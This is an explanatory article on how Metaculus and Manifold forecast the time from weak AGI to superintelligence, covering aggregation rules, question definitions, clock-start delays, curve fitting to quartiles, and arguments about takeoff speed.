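# Forecasts of the Interval from AGI to Superintelligence on Metaculus and Manifold

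## What does it mean to forecast the interval from AGI to superintelligence?

Metaculus and Manifold are websites where anyone can register and forecast future events. One of the most-cited questions on Metaculus concerns the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Both sites also host forecasts of the interval from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. This interval is the time between a stated AGI milestone and a stated superintelligence milestone.

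Neither AGI nor superintelligence has a settled definition, and forecasts vary a great deal with the definition used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two milestones sound similar. Metaculus defines its milestones by tests instead. Its "weakly general AI" (weak AGI) has to pass a short list of tests, and its stricter "general AI" has to pass harder ones and a robotics task. An interval measured from weak AGI starts earlier, so it will usually be longer.

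Writers on AI call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, which is fast (or hard) or slow depending on how long it takes. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) describes a hard takeoff as one where business continues as usual until someone builds a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. In a slow takeoff, AI with the equivalent of an IQ of 100 gives way to AI at 110, then 120, with no sharp transition at any point. The interval measures only how long the takeoff lasts, so two years of steady improvement would give nearly the same number as twenty-three quiet months followed by a sudden jump.

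The length of the interval matters because people need time to notice that AGI exists, test what it can do, and respond before something far more capable arrives. A ten-year interval would leave time for ten annual reviews, but a six-month interval could fall entirely between two of them. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They want AI companies to track how much AI is speeding up AI research, which they consider the most relevant early sign of rapid gains.

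### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that forecasters on the site submit probabilities and are scored on them, without buying shares or staking money. For a yes/no question, a forecaster enters one probability. For a date or a quantity, the forecaster shapes a probability curve with sliders and can add up to five humps with different weights. The curve can therefore show that someone expects the interval to last either a few weeks or several decades, with little probability in between.

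The site then combines individual forecasts into the community prediction, which it displays to visitors. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count more. On a yes/no question, the result is a weighted median. With equal weights, forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20% would have a median of 60%, which would drop to 50% if the middle forecaster withdrew. On a question about a date or a quantity, Metaculus merges the individual curves into one weighted curve.

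Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) is the question that bears most directly on the interval. Forecasters predict the number of months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI, and the question had 357 forecasters in October 2026. By the site's rule of thumb, about √357, or 19, new or updated forecasts are enough to change the aggregate substantially. If all 357 forecasts were still standing, the newest 19 would hold about 42% of the weight, so a small share of forecasters can move the aggregate by changing their predictions. An old forecast can stay in the aggregate for nearly thirteen years without being renewed, because Metaculus by default withdraws unrenewed forecasts after 10% of a question's lifetime, and this question runs from December 2021 to January 2150.

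### Medians, quartiles and logarithmic scales

Visitors mostly see the median and the two quartiles of the merged curve. Half of the probability lies on each side of the median. A quarter lies below the lower quartile and a quarter above the upper one, so the crowd gives a 50% chance that the answer falls between them. In July 2025, Metaculus displayed a median of 29.9 months for the interval, with quartiles of 8.15 and 120 months.

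The range ran from 0.033 months, about a day, to 600 months, or fifty years. Forecasters could also put probability outside it, and 1.2% lay below a day and 12.1% above fifty years. On a linear axis from zero to 600 months, the first year would take up 2% of the width, too little to draw a sensible difference between a week and six months. A logarithmic scale gives equal width to equal ratios, so the step from one month to ten is as wide as the step from ten to a hundred, and the first year gets about 60% of the axis. The quartiles are lopsided in months, at 22 below the median and 90 above it, but nearly balanced as ratios, since the median is 3.7 times the lower quartile and the upper quartile is 4.0 times the median.

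The forecast's median is 29.9 months, but its mean is at least 97 months. The 12.1% probability of an interval longer than 600 months contributes more than 72 months to that minimum, and the rest comes from giving the remaining probability the lowest values consistent with the quartiles. How far the tail extends beyond 600 months hardly affects the median. Both figures are correct, but a planner concerned about having enough time should probably look at the lower quartile first.

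### How a Manifold price becomes a probability

Manifold, by contrast, is a prediction market that uses play money called mana (M). New users receive M1,000, which they cannot convert into cash. Traders buy YES or NO shares in an outcome, and each correct share pays M1 when the question resolves. If YES shares cost M0.75, the site displays a 75% chance.

The reasoning behind that step is the same as for real money. *Prediction Market FAQ* gives the example of a share that pays a dollar if the sun rises tomorrow but sells for 20 cents. Anyone could quintuple their money by buying it. Purchases push the price up, and traders stop wanting to buy or sell only once the price matches the probability they believe in.

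A buyer on Manifold doesn't have to wait for another person to sell. Manifold matches a trade first against limit orders, which are users' standing offers at a chosen price, and then against an automated market maker, a program that trades with anyone from a pool of shares. In yes/no markets, according to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, the program holds constant a weighted geometric mean of the numbers of YES and NO shares in its pool. With equal weights, this keeps their product constant. Suppose the pool contains 100 YES and 100 NO shares, which corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a trader spends M50 on YES. The program adds 50 shares of each kind to the pool, then pays out YES shares until the product is back at 10,000. The trader receives about 83 shares, and the probability rises to 69%. If the pool had contained 1,000 shares of each kind, the same M50 would have raised the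 probability only to 52%.

A Manifold price depends on how much mana people bet and how much liquidity the market has, while a Metaculus aggregate depends on how many people forecast and how recently. When liquidity is low, one confident trader can move a Manifold price a long way, at least until someone bets against the move.

### Three ways to ask about the interval

The interval is S − A, where A is the date of the AGI milestone and S is the date of the superintelligence milestone. A platform can forecast it in three ways.

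On an interval question, forecasters predict the time between the two milestones directly. The Metaculus question above collects a full probability distribution over that time, while a yes/no market gives the probability for only one cutoff. For example, one Manifold market is about whether six months or less will pass between the milestones, with user polls determining when each has been reached. A price of 30% would imply a 30% chance of an interval that short, but it wouldn't show how the other 70% is spread over longer intervals, such as one year or fifty.

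A pair of date questions addresses the interval indirectly, through separate forecasts for A and S. In October 2026, the best-known pair on Metaculus had medians of 3 September 2027 for weak AGI and 8 November 2030 for general AI, about 38 months apart. The later milestone, general AI, need not be superintelligence. Even if it were, two separate date forecasts wouldn't determine the interval. Suppose AGI is equally likely to come in 2028 or 2030, and superintelligence in 2031 or 2035. If early AGI goes with early superintelligence, the interval is three or five years. If early AGI goes with late superintelligence, it is seven years or one. The date forecasts are identical in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires a forecast of how the two dates are related.

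The last approach is to ask which of two events will come first. Metaculus asks, for example, "Will mind uploading happen before AGI?", which stood at 0.5% in October 2026. Some of these questions bear on takeoff. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* discusses one on whether the world economy will double within four years before it first doubles within one. A yes would mean that very rapid growth came before even faster growth, and so that superintelligence had not arrived entirely without warning. Metaculus also has a multiple-choice version, "Which AI world will come to pass before 2050?", in which forecasters divide 100% among several scenarios and the question resolves to whichever occurs first. Order is often easier to judge than duration, and forecasters can answer without committing to a date. However, estimating a length of time from the order of events takes further assumptions about the economy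 or the technology.

### Conditional questions and linked questions

Every interval question is conditional on AGI being built, since otherwise there is no interval to measure. Forecasters who answer "30 months" are estimating the wait after AGI, and they may think AGI itself is two years away or sixty. A set of Metaculus questions that begin "Five years after AGI" are conditional in the same way. In October 2026, Metaculus gave a 4.5% chance that human mind uploading will have happened by five years after AGI and a 0.5% chance that it comes before AGI, but neither figure is a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

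Metaculus also has a format for conditional forecasts, called the conditional pair. It joins a parent question to a child question, and forecasters give one answer for the child if the parent resolves yes and another if it resolves no. Once the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the branch that did not come true and does not score forecasts on it. Originally, both questions had to be yes/no questions. *Metaculus Introduces Conditional Continuous Questions to Explore Relationships Between Events* (christian, 2023) describes a May 2023 change that lets the child ask for a date or a number, while the parent stays yes/no. Forecasters could then give one probability curve for the date of superintelligence if AGI arrives before 2030, and another if it does not.

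An overall forecast is the sum of the conditional forecasts, each weighted by the probability of its condition. In an invented example, AGI has a 60% chance of arriving before 2030. Superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving before 2032 if AGI meets that date, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of superintelligence before 2032 is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 32%. Quoting the 50% without its condition would overstate this chance by 18 percentage points.

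A link between two questions is much weaker, because it records only a user's opinion that they are related. Hickman (2026), in *Announcing the Question Links Contest for Metaculus's Spring Cup, $5k Prize Pool*, invited users to link questions that they thought bore on each other, and promised each participant a forecasting bot that would revise its answer to one question when its answer to a linked one changed. A link doesn't affect how either question resolves, and it doesn't give a probability of superintelligence given AGI. The same is true of the related questions that Metaculus lists under the interval question, since forecasters may have answered one without considering the other.

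### Why medians do not add

Adding the median interval to the median date for AGI does not, in general, give the median date for superintelligence, even if every forecast involved is sound.

Take two waits, one until AGI and one from AGI to superintelligence. Let each last 1, 2 or 12 months with equal chance, and let them be independent, so that the length of one tells you nothing about the other. Each has a median of 2 months. The total has nine equally likely values:

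| | Second wait: 1 | Second wait: 2 | Second wait: 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First wait: 1** | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| **First wait: 2** | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| **First wait: 12** | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In order, the nine totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 13, 13, 14, 14 and 24 months. Their median is 13, but the medians of the two waits add up to 4. Each wait is probably short, but there is a five in nine chance that at least one is long. Means do add, so each wait averages 5 months and the total averages 10.

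This result depends on the two waits being independent. If they always had the same length, the total would be 2, 4 or 24 months, and its median would be 4, the sum of the two medians. AI forecasts have the long tails that make this problem significant. According to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21*, the Metaculus forecast for a first AGI in February 2021 had a median of 2036 and quartiles of 2029 and 2059, seven years before the median and twenty-three years after it.

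Subtracting medians fails in the same way. Subtracting the first wait's median of 2 months from the total's median of 13 leaves 11 months for a wait whose own median is 2. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent*, a LessWrong post, subtracted the then-current median for weak AGI, April 2026, from that for general AI, January 2031, and got about 57 months. The interval question stood at 25.82 months. One commenter correctly replied that the numbers could differ even if the same people had answered all three questions and each of them was consistent. But that doesn't establish how much of the 31-month discrepancy the shape of the probability curves can explain.

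## What starts and stops the clock in the Metaculus questions?

Metaculus has two interval questions. Both start the clock at weak AGI and count in months. Matthew Barnett wrote the older one in May 2020, and its clock stops at the first superintelligent oracle, meaning an AI that is superintelligent at answering questions. A user called casens wrote the newer one in December 2021, and its clock stops at the first superintelligent AI. In October 2025, the newer question had 332 forecasters and the older one had 240.

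| | Oracle question (number 4123) | Superintelligent-AI question (number 9062) |
|---|---|---|
| **Clock starts** | Weak AGI | Weak AGI |
| **Clock stops** | First superintelligent oracle | First superintelligent AI |
| **Range of the scale** | 0.033 to 360 months | 0.033 to 600 months |
| **Opened** | 5 May 2020 | 30 December 2021 |
| **Closes** | 1 January 2200 | 1 January 2150 |
| **Scheduled resolution** | 1 January 2300 | 1 January 2200 |

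Both scales are open at both ends. A forty-year interval falls within the newer question's scale but above the top of the older one's. The closing dates are too distant to constrain forecasts much. If weak AGI arrived in 2030, even a fifty-year interval would end seventy years before the superintelligent-AI question closes.

### The tests for weak AGI

The date question for weak AGI resolves when someone has devised, tested and publicly announced the first such system. The system has to pass four tests, which *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent* lists in full:

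- **Conversation.** The system reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest, last held in 2019, with a silver medal reserved for a program that could pass for a person in text.
- **Winograd schemas.** It scores at least 90% on a robust set of these puzzles, in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The vase didn't fit in the box because it was too big", "it" is the vase, but with "small" in place of "big", it is the box.
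- **School mathematics.** It does as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admissions exam, from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that meant a score of 600. It works from images of the pages, and its training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams, though any amount of other mathematics is fine.
- **A video game.** It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

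Metaculus requires a single system to do all of this. The system must be unified enough that it can, for example, explain how it solved an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. Four specialised programs behind a single chat window wouldn't count.

In a discussion under Grilo's *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (2025), a commenter called fergusq argued in January 2026 that a system which is clearly not a general intelligence could pass every test. This seems right under the criteria. A developer could train an existing language model further on Winograd schemas, SAT-style problems and the Atari game. The result would still be one neural network, so the rule about unity wouldn't exclude it, but it might be no better than before at anything else. None of the four tests checks for broader ability. Defenders of the question reply that a single system able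 to handle four such different tasks would in practice be able to handle many others, and they may be right.

### Which weak AGI starts the clock?

The superintelligent-AI question doesn't make clear whether its "weak AGI" is the one with the four tests. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent* examines the question but leaves this uncertain. In the discussion with Grilo, fergusq read the question as relying on the definition in the weak AGI date question, and Grilo, who had quoted from the superintelligent-AI question's text, didn't dispute this. That reading is probably correct. The evidence for the oracle question is thinner, but the natural reading is that the same four tests start its clock too, since its title also contains "weak AGI" and Metaculus lists the date question beside it.

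That leaves some doubt about when the clock starts in the two interval questions. Both have "created" in their titles, whereas the date question also requires testing and a public announcement. If a company built a qualifying system in March, tested it in June and announced it in September, the clock could start in March or September, depending on how literally Metaculus takes "created", and the six-month difference would be a fifth of a thirty-month interval.

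### What counts as superintelligent AI?

Casens' definition, which Grilo quotes, requires a superintelligent AI to do "any task humans can perform in 2021" at least as well as the best people in that field. The examples include competing at the top level in e-sports and physical sports, preparing and serving food, giving psychotherapeutic support, and making discoveries that could have won a Nobel Prize in 2021. The AI may do the tasks itself or design other systems to do them. For instance, it could design one robot that beats professional footballers and another that performs brain surgery, even if neither could do the other's job.

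If an AI gains abilities one by one, there is no obvious moment when it has them all, so the definition adds a time limit. The AI counts as superintelligent once it can either do any given task or acquire the ability in less than seven days. During that time it may use the internet, and computing power and other resources similar to those of other AIs of its time.

This milestone is lower than superintelligence in the usual sense, since the AI only has to equal the best humans. It is also broader, because it includes physical work. The clock would keep running if an AI surpassed every living scientist but had no way to produce a competent robot footballer. How much the physical requirement matters depends on whether the AI only has to design the robot or a working one has to exist. If a design is enough, a clever enough AI might well produce one within the week. If a working robot has to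 be ready by the end of the week, the speed of factories and suppliers matters too, and the recorded interval could include years of robot manufacturing after AI had overtaken people at all intellectual work. The wording requires the AI to "be capable of designing" such systems, which favours the first reading but does not quite settle the matter.

The standard is fixed at what people could do in 2021, so the AI doesn't have to match anything new that people working with AI may be able to do in 2030.

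### General AI is a different milestone

It is easy to confuse this end point with general AI. The analyst in *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent* did so, concluding that the interval question and the general AI question shared a definition of strong AI. General AI requires one system to pass these four tests:

- **A harder Turing test.** The conversation lasts two hours and can include text, images and audio. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and to try to expose the machine.
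- **Assembling a model car.** With suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, the system builds a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent.
- **Broad knowledge.** It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled.
- **Programming.** It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a benchmark of coding tasks, and only its first answer to each problem counts.

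For the Turing test and the model car, a single successful demonstration is enough.

The MMLU requirement has become easier. It used to include a minimum of 75% in every subject as well as a 90% average. The February 2026 version, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, includes only the average. A system that scored 50% in five subjects could now meet the requirement by averaging about 94% in the other 52. Forecasts from different years may therefore refer to different milestones.

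People can pass all four of these tests, so an AI that meets casens' definition could pass them too, after a week's preparation at most. But an AI that chats convincingly, builds a model car, and does well on multiple-choice and programming tests may be far from making a Nobel-level discovery. General AI should therefore be possible no later than superintelligent AI, and possibly much earlier. The analyst subtracted the date for weak AGI from the date for general AI, so the result covered only part of the wait that the interval question measures. Correcting this mistake makes the discrepancy harder to explain, because the interval forecast was already the shorter of the two figures.

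### Why an oracle should come no later

An oracle, in the sense Bostrom popularized, is an AI that only answers questions, so it doesn't need robots or reliability over long chains of actions. A general superintelligence can also act, for example by running a company, operating machines or carrying out a plan over several months.

A general superintelligence, with superhuman competence at all intellectual tasks, can presumably also answer questions with superhuman competence, since that is one of those tasks. If someone builds one before any oracle exists, its owners can use it as an oracle the same day by restricting it to answering questions. The first oracle would therefore arrive no later than the first general superintelligence.

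If both clocks start together, a forecaster who accepts this argument should never give the oracle a higher median than superintelligent AI, or a higher value for either quartile. When one wait is never longer than another, its median and quartiles can't be higher either.

The argument depends on how capable the AI has to be in each question. Casens' superintelligent AI only has to match the best humans. If an oracle has to be far better than the best humans at answering questions, an AI that merely equals them at everything could stop the newer question's clock first. The argument also depends on whether "oracle" means any AI that can answer questions at this level or only one built solely for that. In the second case, companies might go straight to general systems because customers want AI that does tasks as well as answering questions, and a dedicated oracle might come later or never.

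Haifisch's Metaculus question *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* stood at 77% with 149 forecasters in September 2024. Forecasters could have contributed to the remaining 23% without rejecting the argument. Someone who expected the first superintelligence to be a general system that also answers questions would expect both milestones on the same day, and a tie doesn't count as "before".

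### What happens if the clock starts late?

An AI may be able to pass the weak AGI tests long before anyone shows that it can. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, considered three of the four tests met, all but the Atari game. He credited OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

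Mollick's list is good evidence that the tests had become easy for AI, but it falls far short of starting the clock, because Mollick credits three different models with one test each and the criteria require a single system that passes all four. Somebody would have to run every test on one model under the stated conditions and publish the results. AI companies have little reason to do that when the tests include a 1980s video game and a chatbot contest that no longer takes place.

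The SAT test also requires that a system's training data include no more than nine SAT exams. Developers train language models on so much internet text that it probably includes more than that. Under a literal reading of the rule, even a superintelligence would fail the test if it had been trained on too many exams. Traders on the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* pointed out this problem, and one of them doubted that anyone would remove the exams just to satisfy Metaculus. The market's creator planned to go by expert consensus instead of the strict criteria.

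The effect on the interval is simple arithmetic. Let the true interval run from the day an AI could first pass the tests to the day superintelligent AI first exists. Then:

recorded interval = true interval − delay in recognising weak AGI + delay in recognising superintelligent AI

Suppose an AI that could pass all four tests exists in January 2026, nobody completes the tests until January 2028, superintelligent AI arrives in July 2028, and everyone recognises it at once. The true interval is 30 months but the recorded one is 6, so the takeoff would look five times as fast as it was. If superintelligent AI had arrived in November 2027, before the official start, the recorded interval would be minus two months. The scale has no negative numbers, so the nearest available answer would be "less than 0.033 months", the same as for an AI that became superintelligent within hours.

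A delay distorts short intervals more than long ones. A one-year delay shortens a 36-month interval by a third, but a 15-month interval by four-fifths. The second delay in the formula lengthens the interval, and it could be long because somebody would have to check many tasks before declaring an AI superintelligent. The two delays would cancel only if they were equal.

The clock could also start early. If a company trained a model specifically for the four tests, perhaps for the publicity, Metaculus might have to count it as weak AGI even if it was no more general than its competitors. The recorded interval would then be longer than the actual takeoff.

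Secrecy is another possible cause of delay. Metaculus' *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known, how many hours* is about how long before that public disclosure historians will decide the first AGI came online. The median of 60 forecasters was 1,210 hours, or about 50 days, with quartiles of 9 days and a little over 7 months. They gave a 16.8% chance of more than 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months. A delay of 50 days would barely affect an interval of several years, but a delay of a year or more would matter, and would add to any time lost because nobody ran the tests.

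The weak AGI date question was still open on Metaculus in July 2026. By that autumn, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for generations. Such proofs cannot start the clock, because the only mathematics in the weak AGI criteria is the SAT section. They would count as progress towards the end point, however, because casens' definition of superintelligent AI includes scientific discovery at the highest level. Much of the true interval can therefore pass before the recorded one begins.

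Forecasters who expect a delay before Metaculus recognises weak AGI should enter shorter intervals than they would give for the takeoff itself. Suppose two forecasters both expect 30 months between an AI that could pass the tests and superintelligent AI. One thinks Metaculus will recognise weak AGI immediately and enters 30. The other expects a delay of 20 months and enters 10. They disagree only about how long recognition will take, but the community prediction combines their answers as though they disagreed about takeoff. For the same reason, a fall in the community prediction could mean that forecasters expect a faster takeoff or only that recognition is overdue.

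A disputed start date can also prevent the question from resolving cleanly. In January 2025, Grilo offered to bet $10,000 that the superintelligent-AI question would not resolve unambiguously by the end of 2028. A year later, fergusq pointed out that superintelligent AI might arrive in time but the question could still resolve ambiguously, because nobody could agree on when weak AGI had begun. Grilo replied that the bet concerned only the date of superintelligent AI, and that no money would change hands if the resolution was ambiguous. Forecasters would still be left without a recorded interval.

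## How long an interval do Metaculus forecasters expect?

The most recent Metaculus community prediction for the interval between weak AGI and superintelligent AI is 28.1 months, and dates from some time after mid-May 2026. The quartiles were 8.45 and 117 months, so forecasters collectively gave a one-in-four chance that superintelligent AI would follow within about eight and a half months of weak AGI, and the same chance that it would take nearly ten years or longer.

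Fewer people have answered the oracle question. In late October 2025, its median on Metaculus was 22.4 months, with quartiles of 5.02 and 159 months. The table gives both forecasts in months, with quartiles in brackets.

| Date | Superintelligent AI | Forecasters | Oracle | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 48 | – | 20.8 | – |
| November 2024 | 42.2 (12.1–141.6) | 283 | 19.7 (4.47–119) | 231 |
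| Early 2025 | – | – | 19.1 (4.99–97.8) | 233 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 (8.15–120) | 320 | – | – |
| Late October 2025 | 32.8 (9.46–135) | 332 | 22.4 (5.02–159) | 240 |
| 2026, after mid-May | 28.1 (8.45–117) | 357 | – | – |

### How the forecasts have moved

The median for superintelligent AI has fallen by about two-fifths since September 2024, when Metaculus displayed 48 months. Nearly all of the fall came before July 2025. By late October the median had risen to 32.6 months, and a few days later it was displayed as 32.8 months beside Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), the date question for weak AGI. It then dropped slightly below its July level.

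Metaculus forecasters came to expect a faster takeoff, but they did not become more confident in ruling out a very slow one. Between November 2024 and the newest reading, the lower quartile of their forecast fell by 30% and the median by 33%, but the upper quartile fell by only 17%. The lower quartile in November 2024 was 12.1 months, so forecasters gave a little under a 25% chance of an interval shorter than a year. That chance has since risen to about a third. Between November 2024 and July 2025, the probability of an interval longer than 600 months rose from 10.7% to 12.1%, and the probability of one shorter than a day fell from 2.1% to 1.2%.

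Figures from other times show no clear long-run decline. *Superintelligence*, an archive of passages from the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes a remark that Metaculus expected AGI in 2029 and superintelligence 41 months later. The remark dates from about August 2022, since the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released a recording of the same post on August 5. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent* reports an interval of 25.82 months. In *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user put the interval at about 10 months, when the Metaculus date for general AI was 2038.

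Only the 25.82-month figure certainly comes from the superintelligent-AI question. The other two could come from either question, and a switch between them might explain part of the difference. But someone who looked up "the Metaculus interval" on these occasions would have found values from 10 to 48 months, and the newest value is slightly higher than 25.82 months, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate the fall since 2024.

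The median could have dropped by a year because people with shorter expectations joined, without any earlier forecaster changing their mind. The number of forecasters rose from 283 in November 2024 to 320 in July 2025. Metaculus gives recent forecasts much more weight, so if none of the earlier forecasters had updated, the 37 newcomers could have held up to about two-thirds of the total weight in July. Their actual share may have been much smaller, because the totals don't show how many earlier forecasters updated.

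### Fitting a curve to the quartiles

The July 2025 forecast is the best for studying the shape of the distribution, because Metaculus displayed both the quartiles and the probability beyond each end of the scale. The upper quartile (120 months) was about 15 times the lower quartile (8.151 months).

A lognormal curve is a natural first approximation for a forecast this wide. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal curve, so an outcome ten times the median is as likely as one a tenth of it. The curve has two parameters. One is the median, 29.87 months. The other is σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, which measures how wide the curve is. On a normal curve the quartiles lie 0.674 standard deviations either side of the middle, so:

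σ = ln(120 / 8.151) / (2 × 0.674) = 2.69 / 1.35 ≈ 1.99

Moving one standard deviation from the median therefore means dividing or multiplying it by e^1.99, or about 7.3, so the middle 68% of the probability lies between four months and eighteen years.

To find the chance of an interval shorter than a year, measure how far 12 months is from the median in standard deviations:

ln(12 / 29.87) / 1.99 ≈ −0.46

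The fitted curve gives about a 32% chance that superintelligent AI follows weak AGI within a year, because about 32% of a normal curve lies below −0.46. The 2026 quartiles give 33% by the same method. This result doesn't depend much on the choice of curve. Any curve with the same lower quartile and median must give between 25% and 50%, because twelve months lies between them, much closer to the lower quartile.

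The fit is worse at the extremes, where the crowd put more probability than the fitted curve does. The curve gives a 6.6% chance of an interval longer than 600 months, which is 1.51 standard deviations above the median, but the crowd gave 12.1%. For an interval shorter than a day, the curve gives 0.03% and the crowd gave 1.2%.

Part of the reason is probably that the scale has no separate place for "never". A forecaster who thinks governments will ban superintelligence, or that it isn't possible, can only put the probability of "never" above 600 months. One distribution that allows for this gives a 9% chance that superintelligent AI never follows, and spreads the other 91% lognormally with a median of 24 months and a σ of 1.77. It puts 25% of the total probability below 8.15 months, 50% below 29.9 months, 74% below 120 months and 12.1% above 600. This matches the upper part of the crowd's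 forecast almost exactly, but gives far less probability to the first day than the crowd does.

The better fit doesn't prove that forecasters assign 9% to "never". The combination has one more adjustable number than the plain lognormal curve, so it was bound to fit better, and a minority who expect the interval to last centuries would produce the same bulge. But if forecasters do assign 9% to "never", the crowd's median interval, given that superintelligent AI arrives at all, was closer to two years than to two and a half. The chance of an interval under a year is 32% either way.

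The excess below one day is harder to interpret. Some forecasters may expect an AI to improve itself beyond human level within hours. Others may expect the measured interval to start so late that superintelligent AI already exists by then.

### Months, years or decades

The fitted curve and the displayed figures together imply that the July 2025 crowd gave about a 32% chance to an interval of under a year, 43% to one to ten years, 13% to ten to fifty years, and 12% to anything longer. Takeoffs of months, years and decades therefore all had substantial support. The fitted curve gives only about an 8% chance that the interval falls between two and three years, so the "29.9 months" figure doesn't mean that Metaculus expects superintelligence two to three years after AGI.

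This spread is also much larger than the change over time. The median changed by a factor of 1.7 from September 2024 to 2026, while the upper quartile in the newest forecast is 14 times the lower quartile. The change in the median is therefore little reason to revise a plan based on the 2024 forecast.

Forecasts of the interval vary widely, even among people who are trying to be accurate. The main argument for a short interval is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. In *Superintelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano discuss at length how quickly this would happen. Yudkowsky has argued for decades that superintelligence could arrive suddenly, while Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects a more gradual takeoff. Christiano argues that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before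 AI which is great at it, so research will speed up a little before it speeds up a lot. Yudkowsky replies that the mediocre AI might come only a month earlier. He compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average and grows without limit if it produces 1.001.

The blogger found the comparison confusing because nothing in AI research corresponds to neutrons dying out. To think it through, the blogger imagined Elon Musk with a computer for a brain, immortal and alone, looking for ways to improve his own algorithms. The first breakthrough takes a year and makes him slightly smarter. The second might take longer, because he has already found the easiest improvement, or less time, because he is now better at research. An intelligence explosion requires his gains in research ability to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding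 improvements.

The interval depends heavily on whether each breakthrough takes more or less time than the last. Suppose that superintelligence is twenty breakthroughs away, the first takes three months, and each one after that takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took. If the multiple is 0.8, all twenty take about 15 months. If it is exactly 1, they take five years, and if it is 1.2, they take about 47 years. Nobody knows the multiple well enough to choose between 0.8 and 1.2, so a forecaster could reasonably put substantial probability on all three outcomes. A logarithmic scale suits the question because the uncertain multiple compounds with each breakthrough.

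Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* adds several reasons to expect a longer gap. Shortages of computing power, or some basic limit of current methods, might slow progress only after AGI has arrived. Training data may make it easier to improve within the human range than to go beyond it. AI systems also have very uneven skills. One that beats human experts at a task may be far better than them in some respects and foolish in others, for instance losing track of the problem altogether. Casens' definition for the superintelligent-AI question requires the AI to match the best people at every task, so a single persistent weakness would prolong the interval.

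Forecasters can give a long interval without expecting a slow takeoff, because weak AGI is such a low bar. Someone might expect eight years of progress from weak AGI to AI that can do what people do, and then only six months to superintelligence. That person would enter 102 months and appear to expect a slow takeoff. Forecasts of this kind probably account for some of the quarter of the probability that lies above 117 months.

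The community prediction also doesn't show whether individual forecasters are unsure or disagree with each other. All 357 could have entered nearly the same wide curve, or a third could be sure that the interval will last months, a third that it will last years and a third that it will last decades. The combined curve could look the same in both cases. In the second case, at least two-thirds of the forecasters would turn out to be wrong, and it would be worth finding out why each group is so sure.

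### Does the oracle come first?

The median and quartiles of the forecast interval to an oracle should be no higher than those for superintelligent AI, because a general superintelligence could also serve as an oracle. The probability that the interval exceeds any given length should also be no higher for the oracle. Both forecasts change over time, so they should be compared only at about the same date. Metaculus's median for the oracle was 19.1 months in early 2025, but no forecast for superintelligent AI is close enough in date to compare with it.

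In November 2024 the forecasts were consistent, with the oracle expected sooner than superintelligent AI. Metaculus displayed quartiles of 4.47 and 119 months for the oracle and 12.1 and 141.6 months for superintelligent AI, and the oracle's median was less than half that of superintelligent AI. Forecasters also gave the oracle a 3.9% chance of arriving within a day of weak AGI, compared with 2.1% for superintelligent AI.

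The agreement was already weak for very long intervals. Forecasters gave a 16.1% chance that an oracle would take more than 360 months. For superintelligent AI, Metaculus displayed no figure at 360 months, but forecasters gave a 25% chance of exceeding 141.6 months and a 10.7% chance of exceeding 600. A straight line between those two points on a logarithmic time scale gives about 16% at 360 months. The two forecasts were therefore about equal at 360 months, even though one milestone should be considerably easier to reach.

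By late October 2025, the two forecasts had crossed. The oracle forecast still had the lower median (22.4 months against 32.8) and the lower first quartile (5.02 months against 9.46), but its upper quartile was 159 months, against 135 for superintelligent AI. Taken literally, forecasters gave some chance to there being an AI that could match the best people at everything while there was still no AI that was superintelligent at answering questions.

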